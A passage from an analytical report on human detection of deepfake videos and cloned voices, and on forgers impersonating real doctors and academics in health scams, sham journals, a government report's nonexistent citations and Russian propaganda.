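Accuracy varied widely between speakers, which the averages do not show. Adults were 39 percentage points less likely to judge the Lindzen deepfake correctly than the authentic Lindzen clip. Doss and colleagues describe this as a fall of nearly half, which implies that about 80% of adults judged the real clip correctly and about 40% the fake. Adults, principals, teachers and pupils were all worse at detecting the fakes of the two scientists than at recognising the real clips. Results for the two activists were mixed, and pupils were better at detecting those fakes than at recognising the real videos.

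The experiment cannot show whether scientists are easier to fake convincingly than activists, because each speaker had only one deepfake and the videos differed in ways the researchers did not control. Thunberg's fame might help explain her mixed results, but Seibt's were also mixed, and she is far less famous.

The 39-point figure is also a poor measure of an attack on expert consensus, because the fake Lindzen agreed with most climate scientists. A viewer who had never heard of him would expect that from an MIT meteorologist and had little reason to be suspicious. The fake Gallaudet is a better example, because he accepts the consensus and the deepfake made him deny it. Adults also found his fake harder to identify than his real clip, so a deepfake that denies the consensus can deceive viewers too.

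### Knowing what the speaker thinks

Participants also ticked which features of each clip had helped them decide. In all five populations, people who said they had relied on familiarity with the speaker's views were 38 to 48 percentage points more likely to recognise an authentic clip. The gain was smaller for deepfakes, which adults and principals who relied on familiarity were about 22 points more likely to spot, and the result for adults was only marginally significant. Familiarity made no clear difference for pupils or university students. The paper's text attributes the principals' figure to teachers, but the detailed results show a smaller, non-significant gain for teachers.

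This result is the most relevant to impersonated scientists, because a viewer who knows that Gallaudet accepts climate change has an excellent reason to doubt a clip in which he denies it. That reason does not depend on visible flaws in the video, so it should still hold when those disappear. Doss and colleagues make the same argument for teaching people to consider who is speaking and how credible the content is.

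The evidence is only correlational, though, because nobody was randomly assigned to know Lindzen's views. People who judge a clip to be real may tick "familiar with the person's views" afterwards because the statement sounded right, which would inflate the apparent benefit of familiarity for authentic clips. Someone who is confidently wrong about a speaker's views would reject the real clip and accept the fake. The best test would be to tell a random half of participants what each scientist has said and see whether they catch more fakes than the other half.

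Adults, principals and teachers who relied on overall video quality were also 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to catch a deepfake, and relying on facial features helped several groups. But these fakes had obvious weaknesses. The researchers animated a still image of the speaker with movements copied from someone else's video and kept that person's voice, so anyone who knew how Lindzen sounds could have caught his deepfake by the voice alone.

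Among adults, the chance of catching a fake fell by 0.6 percentage points with each additional year of age, or 12 points over 20 years. Conservative adults and principals did about 10 to 15 points worse than liberal ones, but conservative teachers did better than liberal teachers. Most groups also got worse at spotting deepfakes as the survey went on. Seeing several clips without feedback seems to have made people more confused, and Doss and colleagues warn that exposure to fakes alone is unlikely to train people to spot them.

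### What the climate experiment could still reveal

Doss and colleagues did not report whether the videos changed anyone's beliefs about climate change, and people who recognise a fake may still be influenced by it.

The climate survey may contain the data needed to test whether seeing two sceptical scientists lowers perceived consensus. It asked about people's own beliefs and their perceptions of scientific consensus, and a random group answered these questions after the videos. What the two scientists appeared to say was also randomised. Some people saw the real Gallaudet and the fake Lindzen, who both accepted climate change, while others saw the fake Gallaudet and the real Lindzen, who were both sceptical. Each pair contains one deepfake. If half of the 3,035 participants answered the questions after the videos, about 380 of them would have seen each pair, and their answers could be compared.

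Such a comparison would be cheaper than a new experiment, but it would have flaws. The two activists add noise, and people who have spent several minutes looking for fakes are not ordinary viewers. It would also test only the effect of what scientists say, not whether a deepfake has more effect than the same words in print.

### Recognising fakes made in 2025 and 2026

Lee and Hameleers made their deepfake in or before 2021, and Doss's team used a method that is now old. Several recent studies have tested people on newer material.

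In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used the most relevant kind of video, in which a single person addresses a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They generated 2,420 five-second clips with seven systems released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged whether muted clips were real or fake. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers judged scenes of crises, and in *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged historical, film and nature footage.

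Barrington, Cooper and Farid (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and asked 300 listeners which recordings were real. Müller and Choong (*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged speech from 138 synthesis systems.

| Study | Fakes | Fakes judged fake | Real material judged real |
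|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking, muted video | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crisis scenes from closed-source generators | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Clips generated from a text description | 43% | 64% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Müller and Choong | Synthetic speech, old and new systems | 71.2% | 64.1% |

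Viewers were somewhat better at spotting deepfakes than Shykula and colleagues suggest when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance. Viewers called 52.6% of the deepfakes fake but only 24% of the real clips, whereas somebody guessing at random would call half of each fake. In Goldman's terms, a judgment of "fake" has a likelihood ratio of 52.6 divided by 24, or about 2.2. If a clip is initially as likely to be fake as real, that judgment raises the probability that it is fake to about 69%, so a viewer's suspicion is weak evidence.

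Shykula's team made some clips from a text description alone and others by animating a frame from a real video, which is a natural way to fake a real scientist. Viewers were worse at detecting the animated clips, the kind that matters most here, and on the published counts caught only about 35% of them. For the hardest system they caught 25%, and they wrongly called 24% of real clips fake, so they could barely tell the two apart. The same volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections of older-style deepfakes, which mostly altered or animated faces.

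Detection rates vary a great deal between generators. In Shykula's study, viewers caught about three quarters of the clips from two of the commercial systems. In *Synthetic Realities*, animated clips were the easiest to identify, at 79%, and clips generated from text were the hardest. Because the subjects and the software differed, no single detection rate describes current video. It is safest to assume that a forger who can choose among generators will pick one whose clips people cannot detect.

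Muting the clips removed clues such as lips out of step with speech. It also removed the content, and Doss's results suggest that knowing what a speaker would say helps viewers most. Detection rates for silent clips of strangers may therefore understate how well people would do with a familiar scientist saying something out of character. Barrington's team cites a large study of political speeches in which people were right at least 80% of the time, but notes that listeners knew most of the speakers well; few climatologists are that familiar.

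### Cloned voices

Doss's deepfakes used the wrong voice, but a forger today could clone the right one. Barrington and colleagues played 304 listeners pairs of recordings and asked whether both came from the same person. Listeners said yes about 80% of the time when one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker. The typical listener said yes about 11% of the time when the recordings came from two different people with similar voices.

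In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested voice clones of 100 American public figures and found a lower rate. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses. They judged two real recordings of the same celebrity to be the same person only 69% of the time, because people's voices change from one interview to another. The clones therefore scored only about 10 points below real recordings.

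In about 78% of trials, listeners failed to match the celebrity's voice to the right name in a list of four. If people cannot recognise celebrities' voices, almost nobody will notice that a cloned epidemiologist sounds slightly wrong, though colleagues, students and family might. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone that fools strangers may not convince listeners who know the speaker's voice well. Those listeners are best placed to expose a faked scientist, but an attacker has the least interest in persuading them.

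In Müller and Choong's study, listeners in 2026 recognised only 64.1% of real clips, down from 72.7% in a similar game in 2021. They caught almost as large a share of fakes as the 72.9% caught in 2021. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of authentic speech, though part of the fall could come from the recordings, since the new game drew its real speech from different collections. The detection rate was steady even though the fakes had changed. Listeners caught about 75% of speech from older kinds of system but only 61.3% from commercial systems, which a forger would be likely to use.

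### Spotting a fake and being persuaded by it

Deepfakes might change people's beliefs even if everyone could detect them. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes an experiment in which 1,346 people watched one of four videos of Donald Trump. Three were deepfakes in which he took back his false statements about wind energy, in either a serious or a joking tone, and the fourth was a genuine control video in which he discussed government spending. All three deepfakes reduced belief in the false statements compared with the control, although nearly 80% of participants recognised the videos as fake.

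The messages in those deepfakes were true, and viewers may have accepted the correction because it was correct. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler found similar evidence for false messages in *Beyond Credibility*. They showed 802 people a politician conveying the same falsehood through a deepfake, a crudely edited video, or a real video with a misleading context. Viewers gave the deepfake and the crude edit low credibility ratings, but both still led to misperceptions, so a forger may not need an undetectable deepfake to mislead people.

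Wegmann's experiment had a similar result. More than half of the people who saw the fully synthetic talk about viruses thought that someone had altered the video, yet they learned as many facts from it as people who saw the original. The talk was accurate. Viewers might absorb false statements just as easily from a video they suspect was altered, but the experiment did not test that.

People may also wrongly reject a genuine video. In the same experiment, 14% of those who watched the original said it had been altered and 39% did not know. Viewers who suspected alteration rated the talk less credible, whether or not they were right.

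Researchers therefore need to test the effects of a doctor's fame and message separately, and some have begun to use famous speakers. Neuroscientists at HSE, a Russian university, played 61 people AI-generated recordings of a well-known doctor and an actress speaking for or against COVID-19 vaccination. About half of the listeners supported vaccination and the rest opposed it. Because both speakers were celebrities, the comparison can show the effect of a medical background among famous people, but not the effect of fame.

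### The combination still to test

Each of these experiments leaves out at least one thing needed to show whether impersonating a scientist works better than an anonymous lie.

| Experiment | Speaker | What varied | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hameleers | Invented WHO doctor | Deepfake, written post or unrelated clip | Belief in a false health claim, willingness to fact-check |
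| Doss and colleagues | Two real scientists and two activists | Authentic video or deepfake with the opposite view | Whether people could tell real from fake |
| Wegmann and colleagues | Unknown presenter | Real or synthetic face and voice | Credibility, and learning from true statements |
| *Resurrecting Historical Figures* | Einstein or Curie | Deepfake or written text | Absorption in a life story, and its credibility |
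| Not yet tested | Living scientist whom participants recognise | Deepfake, written misattributed endorsement, anonymous post or no message | Belief in a false scientific claim, and perceived consensus |

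## The faked videos of Professor David Taylor-Robinson and other doctors

For at least two years, forgers have been publishing fake videos of real doctors, mostly to sell supplements and remedies. A well-documented British case came to light on 11 August 2025. A colleague at the University of Liverpool emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor who works on inequality, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok, which he did not use. The fullest account is *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact.

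### Thermometer leg

Someone altered footage of Taylor-Robinson speaking at a conference of Public Health England, then the government's public health agency. He had been discussing the health divide between north and south, but the altered footage showed him talking about the menopause. In the most popular clip he appeared to describe "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom in which a woman who gets too hot at night sticks one leg out of the covers. Other clips used footage of his appearance before a parliamentary committee in May 2025.

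The same account, @better_healthy_life, posted eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, the agency's former chief executive, also talking about the menopause. They seem to be made from footage of a talk he gave at the same conference, so the forger probably found the footage of both men in the same place. Selbie doesn't use social media and learned about the fakes only when Full Fact contacted him. He called the clip he saw "an amazing imitation" but said its content was "total nonsense".

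Towards the end of the thermometer leg clip, the fake professor recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplements company. He said women he worked with had reported deeper sleep and fewer hot flushes, and pointed viewers to a link in the account's profile.

Taylor-Robinson is not a menopause expert, so the clip both impersonates him and makes him a fake expert. A viewer who looked him up would have found a real professor in a different field. The lessons on fake experts that Cook's team and the Dartmouth group tested might have helped viewers who checked his background, but probably few people do that for a TikTok video about hot flushes.

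The forger's other choices were stranger. One video appears to show Natalia Zubarevich, a Russian economist, discussing the menopause in both American and British accents. Others seem to be fakes of Aseem Malhotra, a doctor whose claims about Covid vaccines Full Fact had already checked several times. Someone trying to weaken a medical consensus would be unlikely to pick an economist, so the forger seems to have wanted people who looked authoritative on camera, with little regard for their field.

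### Six weeks on TikTok

The university reported the videos, and TikTok replied that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them too. A couple of days later TikTok decided that the videos did break its guidelines, so it restricted their visibility and stopped its algorithm from recommending them, but left them up. The Health Foundation, a charity that funds Full Fact's health work, then brought the case to Full Fact, which emailed TikTok on 24 September, 44 days after the colleague's warning. TikTok then permanently banned the account and blamed a moderating error for the delay.

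By then the clip about "thermometer leg" had more than 365,000 views, 7,691 likes, 2,878 bookmarks and 459 comments. The totals do not show how many of the views came after the first complaint.

Full Fact quotes some viewers' comments as a sign of how convincing the fakes can be, but they are weak evidence. One viewer wrote "OMG that's so me" about a habit that she might have recognised whoever described it. Another thought the products sounded worth trying "but expensive". Neither mentioned the professor. Taylor-Robinson's own anecdote is more telling. A friend's wife was almost taken in until her daughter said that the video was obviously fake.

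### Who might have been paid

Wellness Nest uses affiliate marketing, paying people to share links that lead to sales. Many accounts that posted deepfakes linked to its website, and some of the links contained what looked like referral codes. The company told Full Fact that "these affiliate accounts are 100% unaffiliated with Wellness Nest". In an earlier blog post, it said that it had never used AI-generated content and could not monitor affiliates around the world. Full Fact stresses that the links don't show that Wellness Nest ran any of the accounts.

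Full Fact also found a blog explaining how to earn money from Wellness Nest by making deepfakes. It linked to guides on choosing people to impersonate, cloning their voices and getting past the platforms' detection. The company did not answer a question about the blog.

If the referral codes work as such codes usually do, somebody has records of how many sales each account produced. Those records would interest psychologists because they would show whether videos of a cloned professor sell more probiotics than videos of an invented doctor. Full Fact asked whether the links had generated any sales, and Wellness Nest did not say.

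### Whose authority the fakes borrow

Similar fakes have since appeared in many countries. Athni (2026), in *Classifying Physician Deepfakes*, treats them as a form of "AI-powered medical deception" with many faces. For expert consensus, the useful distinction is whose authority a fake borrows, and the cases can be sorted on that basis:

- **A known doctor in his or her own field.** In Australia, a fake of the endocrinologist Jonathan Shaw gave advice on diabetes.
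- **A real doctor outside his or her field.** Taylor-Robinson on the menopause is an example.
- **An invented doctor with a real employer.** Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* concerns supposed clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, which said that it employed nobody by those names.
- **An invented doctor with no real connection.** "Dr Rafael Vega" and "Mr Doctor" are among the Facebook characters in Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by Spanish fact-checkers.

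The Taiwanese cases come closest to the missing experiment, because the forgers chose some of the country's most respected doctors. Chen reports on them for the Taiwan FactCheck Center in *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*. Scammers used the name of Da-Wen Lu, a leading glaucoma specialist, to market eye drops in 2022. In March 2026 they posted several AI-edited versions of him promoting supplements for dry eyes and the heart.

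A faked video showed Jin-Shing Chen, chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital, beside a fake news anchor, recommending herbal lozenges that supposedly reverse pulmonary fibrosis and offering NT$100,000 of his own money to subsidise them. The real Chen has put up a notice outside his clinic that reads "I do not sell medicine."

The reporters looked up three shopping websites that used Lu's identity and found they were registered in Shanxi, Fujian and Arizona, all with privacy services that hid the operators. Many of the products that reached Lu's clinic carried the names of Chinese factories. This suggests a cross-border trade, but the registrations alone don't show who runs it.

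In Belgium, the university hospital UZ Gent warned the public in August 2026 about videos in which its staff seemed to recommend supplements and medicines. One of the victims, Professor Piet Hoebeke, went to the police. According to Newsmonkey's *UZ Gent waarschuwt voor AI-deepfakes* (2026), this was the third major incident in Belgium in six months. Earlier fakes had used Marc Van Ranst and Geert Meyfroidt of UZ Leuven, and the fake Meyfroidt praised a homeopathic slimming product. Bonin's *Vidéo usurpant l'image d'un professeur avec de l'IA* (2026) reports that two months after the UZ Gent warning, the Paris public hospitals filed a complaint over Facebook videos in which the parasitologist Renaud Piarroux appeared to praise a "miracle" product. Hospital warnings like these are evidence that the videos existed, but give little information about how viewers responded.

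*Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026), by the non-profit fact-checking group Science Feedback, describes 18 TikTok accounts that posted videos of AI-generated doctors. The group's staff found them within a few hours by searching for "doctor advice". They recognised some of the faces, including those of the weight loss doctor Garth Davis and two orthopaedic surgeons, Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, who host a podcast. The fake Weening claimed that turmeric lowers blood sugar. One account had left the podcast's logo on the fake Zalzal's cap.

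The accounts had names such as @wellnesstips66 and @health.tips.88. A viewer who had never heard the podcast would have seen an unfamiliar man presented as a doctor, much like an invented expert. Malkoç's "embodied authority transfer" depends on viewers recognising the physician, so it could well apply to Taiwan's famous surgeons but hardly to Weening or Taylor-Robinson, whom most viewers had probably never seen.

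Invented faces have their own advantages. Malkoç cites an experiment in which AI doctor avatars that looked older received higher trust ratings, and suggests that forgers are deliberately exploiting such biases, though the experiment shows only that they could.

### How common the fakes are

The British digital marketing agency Hallam published the most quoted estimate in July 2026, in *1 in 5 top tiktok videos in life impacting industries*. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites another estimate, from the security company Check Point, in its blog post *That Doctor Selling You a Miracle Pill Online?* (2026). *Hirschhausen und Abnehmmittel*, from the German pharmacy news site APOTHEKE ADHOC, covers only fakes of the doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen.

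| Source of the figure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallam | 1,198 top TikTok videos from 25 searches on health, money, education and other subjects | 235 videos (about 20%) with signs of AI generation or assistance |
| Maldita.es | Facebook accounts sharing supposed health advice in English and Spanish | 232 accounts with 81.5 million followers; 36.2% showed AI-generated "doctors" |
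| Check Point, cited by CaraComp | More than 200 fraudulent drug advertisements since October 2025 | About 72% used fake video, cloned voices or stolen professional identities |
| APOTHEKE ADHOC | Fakes of Hirschhausen | More than 2,000 |

Hallam's figures for health are higher than its overall average. EMARKETER's *TikTok's AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users* reports that AI-created videos made up an average of 40% of the top 50 results per health search, compared with 25% for education and 15% for finance. For the search "health tips", the figure was 84%. TikTok objected that the research came "from a marketing agency with commercial interests" and was "not an accurate reflection of our platform", according to The Next Web's *AI-generated 'doctors' peddling fake cures on TikTok are a 'huge danger'*.

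TikTok has a commercial interest in the answer too, so the better objections concern what Hallam counted. The top results of 25 searches are not a sample of what people see in their feeds. The 40% also includes videos made only partly with AI, which might mean a genuine nurse with a synthetic voice-over. Reports of the study also differ on how many of the AI videos came from accounts designed to resemble real doctors. The Guardian (2026) said most did, whereas EMARKETER said some did. The 40% is therefore a poor guide to how often TikTok users see an impersonated doctor.

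In its enforcement report for the third quarter of 2025, TikTok said that 99.3% of the violating content it removed came down before anyone reported it. This percentage covers only what TikTok removed, so it could be the same even if TikTok had missed half of all violating videos. The Next Web nevertheless presents it as evidence that TikTok catches most violating material.

Maldita.es's total of 81.5 million followers also needs careful reading, because it counts a person five times if they follow five of the accounts. It covers all 232 accounts, including those that feature grandmothers and healers, but only about 84 accounts showed AI-generated doctors.

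All these counts may also miss many fakes. Selbie did not know about eight fakes of himself until a fact-checker alerted him, and a less prominent doctor might never find out.

### What the incidents show about belief

Such videos circulate widely. Two of the most popular videos from one account that Science Feedback found had drawn more than 14 million views. There is also decent evidence that some people believe them. In Taiwan, patients brought products to Lu's clinic to ask whether they should take them, and others made appointments with Jin-Shing Chen to ask where they could buy what he had supposedly recommended. Wei-Ming Chen, the superintendent of Taipei Veterans General Hospital, said some patients had spent considerable sums before they managed to see him.

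The evidence that the advertisements have kept patients from treatment is weaker. Jin-Shing Chen worries that cancer patients who put off proper care because of them may lose precious time, but the article gives no individual case or count.

Testimony from clinics is also biased. People who dismissed the video don't make an appointment about it, and neither do people who trusted it completely and are taking the pills. Doctors mostly see those in between, so they cannot tell what share of viewers believed the fake.

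The Taiwanese patients provide one clue about the effect of impersonation. They went to the doctor whose face had been used to sell them the eye drops, so they had noticed who was speaking and cared whether he meant it. But they might have bought the drops from an anonymous advertisement too, and nobody has a comparable group of people who saw the same pitch without the famous face.

A large audience doesn't show that impersonating a real doctor helped a video, because videos of invented doctors also reach many people. The clips on @better_healthy_life featured several real people talking about the same subject, but none of the others drew nearly as many viewers as the thermometer leg video. Taylor-Robinson was hardly a celebrity, so that clip probably became popular more because of its catchy description of a common experience than because of him.

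In these investigations, the fact-checkers recorded views, comments and purchases but did not measure perceived consensus. Nobody asked viewers, before and after they watched, how many doctors would agree with the advice.

### When selling damages a consensus

A seller can profit by persuading a few viewers, but someone attacking a consensus needs to persuade many more. Suppose that each of the 365,000 views of the thermometer leg clip was a different person, and that one in a thousand bought the probiotic. That would be 365 sales, perhaps a good return on a cheap video. If those buyers also lowered their estimate of medical agreement on some question from 90% to zero, the average among all viewers would fall by only 0.09 points, compared with the nine-point drop produced by the Oregon Petition.

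Sellers also have a reason to protect doctors' reputations, since they rely on those reputations to sell their products. The fake Taylor-Robinson did not criticise other doctors, and there was no well-known medical position on thermometer leg for him to contradict.

A faked video directly attacks expert consensus when the product it sells competes with an established treatment, whatever its maker's motive. In a fake described by InSight+, an Australian medical news site, Jonathan Shaw appears to tell a television journalist that metformin, the standard drug for type 2 diabetes, is not enough to manage the disease. He also appears to call professionals who still prescribe it "idiots". The aim was to sell an unapproved product, but the pitch required an eminent specialist to reject what his colleagues do.

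A New Zealand case worked differently. SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), a blog post, describes a fake news interview in which the ophthalmologist Divya Perumal appeared to promote a treatment for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia and call the medical industry a cartel hiding the truth. The story gives viewers a reason to ignore the agreement among doctors without denying that it exists. If a cartel dictates what eye doctors say, then in Goldman's terms a thousand of them count as one. A viewer who believed the story might still answer in a survey that 95% of ophthalmologists reject the treatment, so perceived consensus would look undamaged even though the viewer no longer gave it any weight.

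Faked videos may also make expert consensus look weaker by confusing people. Wei-Ming Chen told the Taiwan FactCheck Center that people start to wonder whether "the medical profession [has] become so chaotic". Someone who thinks that will think doctors agree less than they seemed to before, even if each video was only an advert for a cream. In Britain, NHS England's national medical director, Frankie Swords, said that many clinicians were seeing more patients "who feel worried and confused due to false advice". Both statements are clinical impressions, and Swords was talking about false advice in general.

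Some sellers contradict the consensus even when they have no obvious rival to discredit. Maldita.es studied Facebook accounts that steer followers towards supplements, guides and books, and some of them claimed that mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 cause "turbo cancers". Frightening claims presumably attract attention, which a seller can use whether or not anyone stops getting vaccinated.

People who build an audience with health advice can also use that audience for something else later. Most of the accounts in Science Feedback's investigation did not openly sell anything. Many had far more than the 10,000 followers that TikTok requires before it pays creators for views, and an owner can also sell an account to someone with other purposes. In Taiwan, the FactCheck Center and the National Institute of Cyber Security analysed 74 YouTube channels that featured AI-generated doctors. Fifteen of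 them abruptly switched from health to subjects such as welfare policy, financial crises and war. The institute's researchers think the channels' owners chose the new subjects for engagement and advertising revenue.

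## Papers, citations and propaganda under the names of real academics

Faking a professor's writing is easier than faking a video of them, which takes footage and a cloned voice. A chatbot can write an article in minutes, and the forger needs little more than a real academic's name to put on it. The fake can end up in the databases where researchers look up what other experts have found. Chatbots also credit real scientists with papers that do not exist, so it is often hard to tell whether a false attribution is a fraud or a mistake.

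### The article Spinellis did not write

In *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) investigates an article published under his own name. A colleague at the Athens University of Economics and Business, where he is a professor, found "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" on Google Scholar, liked the title and asked him to summarise it for an MBA newsletter. Spinellis had never seen the article. The Global International Journal of Innovative Research had published it in December 2023 with his name, his university and a valid DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article.

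He thought the text was obviously machine-made. It was formulaic and lacked the empirical evidence it claimed to have, and its reference list included real, influential works that the text never cited. It also used "delve" three times and "dynamic" four times, words that he and others associate with chatbots. Turnitin, a service that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, scored it 100%.

Spinellis then downloaded all 220 of the journal's articles. Chatbots have trouble producing correct citations, so he counted the brackets that usually enclose citations in each article, ranked the articles by that count, and read those at each end of the ranking. He submitted ten of these to Turnitin.

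| Articles | Number he read | Number he judged mostly AI-written | Turnitin scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest apparent citations | 53 | At least 48 | 82%, 97% and three of 100% |
| Most apparent citations | 10 | None | All five below 20% |

The two groups look very different, but the method is slightly circular. Spinellis picked the first group because its articles had few citations, and a lack of citations was also one of the signs he used to judge that they were AI-written. The Turnitin scores are a partly separate check, but they cover only ten articles. He did not read the 157 articles in between, so nobody knows what share of the journal AI wrote.

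The evidence of false authorship is stronger because it doesn't depend on detecting AI. Many articles credited to academics at well-known universities gave wrong contact addresses or Gmail accounts. Two of the supposed authors, Christodoulos Floudas and Georges Guiochon, had died several years before their articles appeared.

The journal's first five articles all carried borrowed names, and the practice seems to have stopped after 52 articles. This timing fits Spinellis's conclusion that the publisher used the names to make the new journal look respectable, so that real authors would pay its $500 fee.

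Nobody seems to have tried to imitate his writing, so this is a misattributed endorsement rather than an impersonation in the strict sense. Imitation was unnecessary, because even a colleague who knew him judged it by the name and the title. But that colleague also exposed the fake by writing to him about it, which a stranger would have had less reason to do.

### Famous names on new journals

A similar case emerged in April 2026, when the cardiologist Eric Topol, who has more than a million followers on social media, announced that his name was on a paper he had not written. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal goes dark after impersonating Eric Topol and others*, five of the six listed authors said they had never seen it, and reporters could not find anyone matching the sixth. The journal's website vanished within hours of Topol's post. The fake paper under Spinellis's name had been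 online for about nine months before his investigation.

NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) describes a network of sham journals that had published more than a hundred AI-generated papers in recent months, some under real professors' names. One appeared on the Google Scholar profile of Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, so a reader who checked his profile to verify the paper would have found it listed with his real work.

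Judging by their titles, the papers credited to Spinellis and Topol don't dispute any scientific consensus. The publishers wanted respectable names, and a controversial claim would have drawn unwanted attention. Someone who wanted to attack a consensus could use the same method, though a paper under a famous name might be removed sooner.

### Seven studies that do not exist

In May 2025 a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. It cited more than 500 sources. Reporters checked them for NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* and found seven that did not appear to exist. They included:

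- **A paper on adolescents' mental health during the pandemic**, credited to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes. She had researched the subject but had not written the paper, and the issue of *JAMA Pediatrics* cited did not contain it.
- **An article on advertising psychiatric drugs for young people**, credited to the psychiatric researcher Robert Findling. His university confirmed that he had never written it.
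- **A study of steroid overprescribing in childhood asthma**, credited to the lung specialist Harold Farber. He denied writing it or working with the other listed authors.
- **A paper on advertising and ADHD medication**, credited to "M. B. Shah". The reporters could not find an ADHD researcher of that name.

Farber had done similar research, but only on one Medicaid programme in Texas, using data from 2011 to 2015. He told NOTUS that this research, even if cited correctly, would not have supported the report's claim about asthma care nationally.

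Some of the real citations were wrong too. The commission cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine, but a statistician on the review said it had not studied therapy. Another researcher said her study, which the commission cited on children's sleep, had tested college students.

A health department spokesperson called the problems "minor citation and formatting errors" and said the substance of the report remained the same. The administration removed the seven references, and NOTUS later reported new errors in the updated version.

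The seven references were a small share of more than 500, but the damage depends on what each one supported. The two papers on drug advertising were the only studies the commission named to illustrate its claim that advertising had increased prescriptions to children, so without them readers had no cited study to check.

### Machine error or forgery?

It remains unclear how the false references got into the report. Officials blamed formatting errors, but those cannot explain citations to papers that don't exist. The references look like typical chatbot errors, combining real researchers, real journals and plausible titles with broken links. In a statement to ABC News, Keyes referred to "what seems to be an error" in the citation of her work (McDuffie and Benadjaoud, 2025, *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies*).

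Crediting a study to M. B. Shah, who cannot be traced, also suggests a mistake, because someone deliberately borrowing a scientist's authority would have little reason to choose a name nobody has heard of. In the journal that Spinellis examined, by contrast, somebody probably chose well-known universities and gave false contact addresses on purpose.

The two can also occur together. The paper with Topol's name on it was a deliberate fraud, but several authors' initials were wrong, perhaps because the forger asked a chatbot for a list of experts and didn't check it.

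A reader who trusts Keyes gets the same false evidence of what she found whether a forger or a careless official supplied it, but intent does affect how easily the reader can discover the problem. The DOI link for Keyes's supposed paper did not work, so one click would have raised doubts. The publisher of the fake paper attributed to Spinellis had registered a genuine DOI that led to a real web page.

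### How a false citation spreads

Invented references often come from chatbots. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports a Red Cross warning that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other models send users looking for journals and archives that do not exist. People also look for individual papers that do not exist. Information for Practice's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* describes a professor who asked the researchers Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore for a 2023 paper to share with his students, though they had never written it.

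Peer reviewers do not always catch such references. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* reports that five of the 17 references in a *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* article did not appear to exist. The article criticised websites where scientists point out flaws in published papers. Its invented references included articles credited to Elisabeth Bik and David Vaux, who are known for exposing such flaws, and to the Stanford professor John Ioannidis.

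The rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers rose fourfold over three years, according to an analysis in *The Lancet* reported by Indicator, a newsletter on digital deception.

Search engines help false papers stay in circulation after journals remove them. The journal took down the article credited to Spinellis, but a copy remained on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. When he wrote his study, that copy was the first result on Google Scholar for "Spinellis business". At least eight of the journal's articles had also been cited. A paper in conference proceedings from Springer Nature, a major scientific publisher, cites an AI-generated one credited to an academic at George Mason University.

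Each new citation makes a fake paper look better supported. If ten authors copy the same invented reference from one another, a reader sees ten scholars relying on the study, but all ten depend on one error. They resemble the slavish followers of Goldman's guru, except that the study they follow does not exist.

Some literature reviews are probably more vulnerable to fake papers than others. Researchers who pool the results of many trials need data from each one, so they should exclude a paper that exists only as a reference when they can't find it. A complete fake article with invented data could get past this check. Authors who cite papers from their titles alone wouldn't discover that a paper doesn't exist.

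Chatbots may also pick up false papers from the web and repeat them as evidence. Spinellis worries that developers will train future models on articles like those he found, but neither he nor the Red Cross tested whether this happens. The Red Cross warned that chatbots invent sources, which they can do without drawing on fake papers.

Chatbots also repeatedly invent the same experts. According to 404 Media, researchers searched for names that language models often produce and found 1,655 records by nonexistent authors on Zenodo, an open repository that issues real DOIs. One common name is "Dr. Elena Vasquez". After US Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti in January 2026, a Facebook rumour about him quoted an "executive director" of that name. These fakes may last longer than those that use a real professor's name, because there is no impersonated person to complain.

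### Cloned professors in Russian propaganda

Some forgers impersonate professors to lend authority to a political message. The best-documented campaign is a Russia-aligned operation that researchers call Operation Overload or Matryoshka. The Bot Blocker project uncovered its faked academics, and the news site The Insider investigated them in December 2024. The Insider's *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims* describes videos that misuse footage of academics from universities including Cambridge, Harvard, Princeton and Bristol.

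Each video opened with genuine footage in which the academic gave their name and usually their university. It then cut to other pictures while an AI clone of their voice spoke, so the forgers never had to match the fake speech to the academic's lips. The cloned voices called for an end to sanctions on Russia and to Western aid for Ukraine, and said Ukraine should give up territory.

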